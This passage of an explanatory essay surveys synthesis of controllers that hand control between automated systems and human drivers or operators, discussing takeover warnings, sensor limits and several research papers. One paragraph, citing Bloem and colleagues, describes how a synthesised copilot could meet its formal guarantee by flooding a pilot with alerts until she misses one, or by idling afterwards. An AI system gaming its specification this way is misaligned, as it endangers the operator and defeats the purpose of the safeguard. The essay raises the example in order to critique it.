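- *Minimal intervention*: it does not ask needlessly.
- *Early warning*: it asks at least T steps before a possible failure, where T is the driver's response time.
- *Conditional correctness*: the automatic controller works correctly until it asks, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

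The algorithm first looks for a controller that never needs help. If none exists, it computes a *counterstrategy*, a graph of the moves by which the surroundings could force a failure. It removes the states less than T steps from failure, because a warning there would come too late. It then searches the rest of the graph for the set of moves with the lowest total weight whose absence would block every path to failure. The automatic controller then only has to work while none of these moves happens, and a monitor alerts the driver to take over as soon as one does.

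Asking the driver to take over early may be needless, since the surroundings might still behave well, and it leaves her in control for longer. She is more likely to be needed if the request comes later. The algorithm minimises the total cost, but it calculates costs as if the surroundings' moves were picked at random from those available, and the engineer has to set the penalty for human control. "Not needlessly" therefore means at the lowest total cost under these assumptions.

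In their example, car A must keep car B in sight, but car C may cut in between them. The road has ten numbered squares, with A on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1. With T = 1, the algorithm finds three combined moves of B and C that should trigger a request, such as B moving to 8 while C moves to 5.

To recognise these moves, the monitor has to know that C was on square 1. But B blocks car A's sensors, so they cover only squares 3 to 6. The algorithm treats the positions of all the cars as inputs that the controller can read. If the sensors are the controller's only source, it cannot check the condition as written. An engineer could detect this problem by checking a formula like G(move → K_m move), where *move* means that the surroundings have just made one of the listed moves.

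The driver also needs to know why she has to take over, which the request leaves out. The monitor has already identified which condition failed, so the car could tell her that another car is blocking its view. T has to include the time she needs to understand this. Li and colleagues mention reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, well below the time budgets suggested by the takeover studies discussed earlier.

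Guarantees of this kind hold only while their assumptions hold. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare the problem to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one. A synthesised copilot could likewise satisfy "if the pilot answers every alert, the team is safe" by sending so many alerts that she misses one. It could also do nothing useful after a missed alert and still satisfy the condition. Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions on human operators and want a system to satisfy its guarantees as far as possible when an assumption fails. The copilot that switches sensors after five seconds of silence does this in a limited way.

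Later work relies less on a perfect human. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) synthesises surveillance-drone protocols that account for the operator's imperfections.

*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that does not know what the person near it is trying to do. In one experiment, a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid, each with a separate goal. The robot adapts its plan to the person's moves. It asks for cooperation only when adapting is not enough, and may then suggest, for example, that the person remove a certain block. The robot is guaranteed to achieve its task if the person eventually does as it asks. This guarantee has no deadline, which is acceptable for moving blocks but not for a car about to lose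 control.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, reverse the roles, so that the human drives and the machine intervenes. They start with a psychological simulation of a driver following another car and use a learning algorithm to reduce it to a model with 13 states. From this model they synthesise a controller that accepts the driver's choice of acceleration when there is no danger, gives her a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high.

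The results are preliminary. In the sample run they print, the car's acceleration differs from the driver's choice in two of the three rows where the controller is supposed to leave it unchanged. They also planned to improve the driver model whenever a test against the full simulation failed, but have not yet done so.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues point out that synthesis methods like the one they use assume the controller can see the driver's entire mental state. In practice, the controller has to guess from signs such as where she is looking. To brake only when the driver has not noticed the danger, the controller would need K_m ¬K_h danger, and a camera showing her eyes on the road does not establish that.
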